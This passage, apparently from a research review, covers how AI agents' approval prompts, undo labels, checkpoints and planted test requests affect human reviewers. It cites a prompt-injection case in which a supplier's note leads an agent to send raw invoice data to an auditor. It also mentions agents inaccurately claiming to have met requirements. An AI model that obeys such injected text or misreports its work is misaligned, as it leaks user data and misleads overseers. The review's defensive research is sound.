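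In a system with strict tiers, most prompts concern actions the user can't easily undo, so a "reversible" badge would rarely appear. The wording matters most for actions between fully reversible and irreversible, such as those the user can undo only in part, at some cost, or with someone else's help.

### The main options

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment examined the design itself, and "inferred" means that results on something similar support it. "Untested" means that the design is only a proposal, with no support from the studies discussed here.

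| Design | Intended benefit | Likely failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "reversible" badge | The user can take it in at a glance | She trusts it without knowing what it covers | Untested |
| A statement of what she can restore, how and until when | She can judge how much harm a mistake would do | She skips it, or the detail makes a false claim more convincing | Inferred |
| A label that appears only after her first answer | She judges the request before anything reassures her | She gives a careless first answer because she can revise it | Untested |
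| A time limit for cancelling or undoing, with no prompt | The agent interrupts her less | She doesn't notice the action in time | Untested |
| A check before the undo period ends | She looks again while she can still act | The reminder becomes one more message to dismiss | Inferred |
| Extra confirmation for irreversible actions only | A rare warning stands out | It isn't rare, or she takes its absence as a sign of safety | Inferred |
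| Planted test requests | The operator learns how many harmful requests people catch | People mistake a real one for a test | Tested as a measure of attention, untested as a way to improve it |

### Spelling out the consequence

The best evidence for a full statement comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which wasn't about undo. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The file name and the recipient look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

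Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to answer 12 requests, half of them harmful. The most basic screen showed only a short description of the action. The fullest one linked the agent's earlier steps to the request in a single statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. The table gives a rough d′ for each screen, calculated from the group totals.

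| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

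People with fuller screens were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They also became readier to refuse, which cost some legitimate work.

Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from showing people more facts. Organising the same facts into a statement about the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be chance. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the statement than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

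The organised screen took about five seconds less than the log but twice as long as the short description. The extra 17 seconds per prompt would add up to 28 minutes over 100 prompts, so screens like this suit a system that asks rarely. People may also read them less carefully at work, where far fewer than half of the requests are harmful.

The consequence statement described what would happen and left the reviewer to decide whether that was acceptable. An undo statement could do the same (inferred). For the folder of old reports, it might read: "Deletes 214 files. You can restore them from the recycle bin until 6 November. Links you have shared will stop working." If the screen said only "reversible", the user would see a judgment without the facts behind it.

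Waghmare and Sufi argue that any claim about recovery should specify what the action affects, who may restore it, what the system has saved, how to restore it and when that will work. Some of their tests show why these details matter. In Git, the documented undo for saving a version brought back the files, but if the user had been merging two lines of work, Git lost its record of the unfinished merge. When a web page had saved only the first edit to a draft, reopening the tab in Safari brought back that earlier draft instead of the latest one. The accurate wording there would have been "You can restore an earlier draft" rather than "reversible".

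Salerno and colleagues also propose showing whether the user can reverse an action and what recovery mechanism is available. Hossain and colleagues add that a screen should link each claim to its evidence and show any gaps. If the system hasn't confirmed that a backup exists, the screen should include a line such as "no backup confirmed" (inferred). Hossain and colleagues also want to test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries. The same test with false statements about undo would show how dangerous a detailed but mistaken label is.

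### More confidence, no more errors caught

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a better-organised screen can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. The study used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and asks for approval before irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent had answered questions correctly. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and four with a redesigned version, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The redesign listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the evidence.

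People judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the redesign. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. They did better with the redesign only because they accepted two more correct answers.

They did catch errors faster, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). With only 12 people, both effects are uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes it.

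The researchers had added the marks by hand, following the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The researchers suspect that these false ticks contributed to the false confidence, though they didn't test the ticks separately. A false "reversible" badge could have a similar effect, since it is also a short, prominent assurance that a user can accept without checking. The effect might be stronger or weaker when people are approving an action instead of judging a finished answer.

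A longer explanation might be reassuring too. In an earlier study with 12 people, the same researchers compared several summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between summaries. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. Similarly, a user who reads a sensible account of how backups work may not ask whether the backup includes her folder.

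### Holding the label back

An approval screen could hide whether an action can be undone until the user has said whether the request matches what she wanted. If the request is to delete a folder, she would then judge whether it is the right folder before learning whether she could restore it from the recycle bin. Delaying the label would be one of the "cognitive forcing functions" that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying, which are features that make people think before they rely on a computer's advice.

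With this design, a user who knows she can revise her first answer a moment later may give it little thought. The design also adds a step to every prompt, so a designer who wants to try it should probably start with the few requests that matter most, though this is untested.

### Undo periods and second looks

Yan suggests that a short countdown could replace the approval prompt for reversible actions, but has not tested the idea. The agent would go ahead unless the user cancelled during the countdown, and the user could also undo the action afterwards.

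Cancelling during the countdown and undoing afterwards offer different protection. While a mail program holds a message for 30 seconds, nobody can read it, so cancelling leaves nothing to repair. Deleting the message after it has gone out may be too late. A delay can protect against some irreversible mistakes, but an undo button helps only if it restores what was changed.

An action that needs approval through a prompt waits until the user answers, but one on a countdown goes ahead when time runs out, even if she has left the room. AWS recommends that an approval request nobody answers in time go to another reviewer or fall back on a safe default. By that standard, a countdown is suitable only when going ahead is the safe default. However, Anthropic's testers blocked only about one dangerous command in seven when prompted, so a countdown that led users to stop as many would do about as well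 as a prompt, with fewer interruptions.

If a user checks the result later, the best time depends on how mistakes spread. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled this for multi-step tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Checking after every step is tedious. But if the user checks only at the end, she has to search the whole record for the first mistake, and the agent must redo everything from there on. If each step takes 20 seconds and the first one is wrong, a check after three steps means redoing one minute of work, and a check after ten means redoing more than three. The model picks the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time, using estimates of the agent's accuracy and of how long it takes to check a result, find a mistake and redo a step.

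The researchers tried the model's checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

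This experiment measured speed, not how many harmful actions people let through. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look for one. Every mistake was reversible, because the only penalty was the time it took to correct the agent and redo the work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that sending an email to the wrong person or permanently deleting a file can do much more harm, and suggest that future work consider compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

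Their results support an early second look at reversible work (inferred). Each check took 38% less time when people checked several times, apparently because they had to think about only the most recent steps. For the folder, this suggests showing the user what the agent deleted as soon as the task is over, while she still remembers what she asked for. Another reminder on day 25 of 30 could catch problems that take time to appear, such as a spreadsheet that broke because it drew on one of the deleted reports.

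The reminder should also show what undoing the action would now involve, since undoing it can destroy later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, removing a database table that an agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had since added to it. More such work can build up during a longer undo period.

People may put off checking for mistakes if they expect someone or something to fix them later. Before building their model, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use real agents. In three attempts at the cooking game, people noticed that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. They said they had overlooked it because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself. Three attempts are very little evidence, but they show how expecting a later correction can lead people to miss a mistake in front of them.

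### Warnings that people still notice

If habituation makes people ignore prompts, an extra confirmation might work better when it appears only for irreversible actions. Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for these actions. But irreversible actions may not be rare. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible. Even a rule requiring confirmation only for high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 prompts in their 1,209 harmless runs, almost one per run, and missed 20 of the 29 identified attack actions.

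Research on older kinds of warning offers some guidance. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010) as evidence that people accept consent requests without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. They also cite Felt and colleagues (2012), who found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions listed before they installed an app. In a large field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

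These findings support using a warning that looks different from an ordinary prompt and names the specific thing at risk (inferred). They don't show which design, if any, people would still notice after hundreds of appearances. Varying the warning's appearance might slow habituation, but users could eventually get used to that too, so showing the warning rarely seems safer than relying on its design.

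The warning should also depend on what the user asked for (inferred). Hossain and colleagues tested the software that detects violations behind their screen, with and without comparing actions to the user's instructions. With the comparison, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. Without the comparison, it caught 30 and raised 15 false alarms. A general alert about sensitive actions thus misses more violations and gives people more reason to ignore it.

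The screen could also require more effort than a click, such as typing the folder's name before deleting it permanently. In Waldron and colleagues' block puzzle, students looked at the target more often when they had to type each move. Typing might also make an approver look more closely, but she might just copy the name from the screen (inferred). Typing the name confirms which folder she is deleting but doesn't show her what is in it. Requiring her to open the file list before the "delete" button becomes active would address the skipped check more directly, though she could open the list without reading it (untested).

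### Planting test requests

An organisation could occasionally insert a harmful request that the agent would never carry out, and record whether the reviewer blocks it. Anthropic's experiment shows that such tests can reveal how little people catch. Regular tests might also help reviewers catch more, because people who sometimes find a fault have a reason to keep looking.

A few tests give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a reviewer catches five out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. An organisation that gives ten tests to each of 100 people could estimate their average rate to within about three percentage points, if the tests were independent. So planted tests are better for comparing screens than for grading employees (inferred). The organisation would also need to plant harmless requests that look suspicious, so that people can't score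 well by refusing anything unusual.

An organisation could use planted requests to test undo labels. The agent never carries out these requests, so a false "reversible" label on one can't cause any damage. The organisation could randomly add the label to half of them and see whether people catch fewer of the labelled ones.

The main danger is that a reviewer assumes a real harmful request is a test and lets it through to see what happens. Telling reviewers that they must treat every request as real, and that a missed test won't count against them, might reduce this risk and would be fairer than testing them in secret, though this idea is untested.

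### The case against mentioning undo

An approver mainly needs to judge whether the agent should do what it proposes, and an undo label doesn't show that. Hossain and colleagues' best screen helped people by showing what the agent had done and what the user had forbidden, neither of which concerned undo. The space and attention taken up by a label could go to facts like these.

The label may also do harm by being false or by making people trust the agent more in general. In a system with tiers, the software can use reversibility to decide when to ask for approval without showing users whether an action can be undone.

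If an approval screen showed a warning only for irreversible actions, users would soon learn that no warning means they can undo the action. Leaving out the warning would then have the same effect as labelling the action "reversible". It would be an especially bad label, because users would also see no warning for any irreversible action that the system had failed to recognise as irreversible.

Leaving out the information causes problems too, because users will still guess whether they can undo the action. Someone who doesn't know about the recycle bin may refuse a useful deletion or fail to restore a file in time. She also can't save her attention for the requests that need it most.

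One untested compromise is to split this information between the approval screen and a later notice. The screen would describe what the agent is about to do and highlight anything the user can't get back. After the agent has acted, the notice would tell her how to undo the action and by when. She would get these instructions when she could use them, too late for them to influence that approval. They might still affect her next decision, because after a week of reading that she can restore each deleted folder, she will probably assume she can restore the next one.
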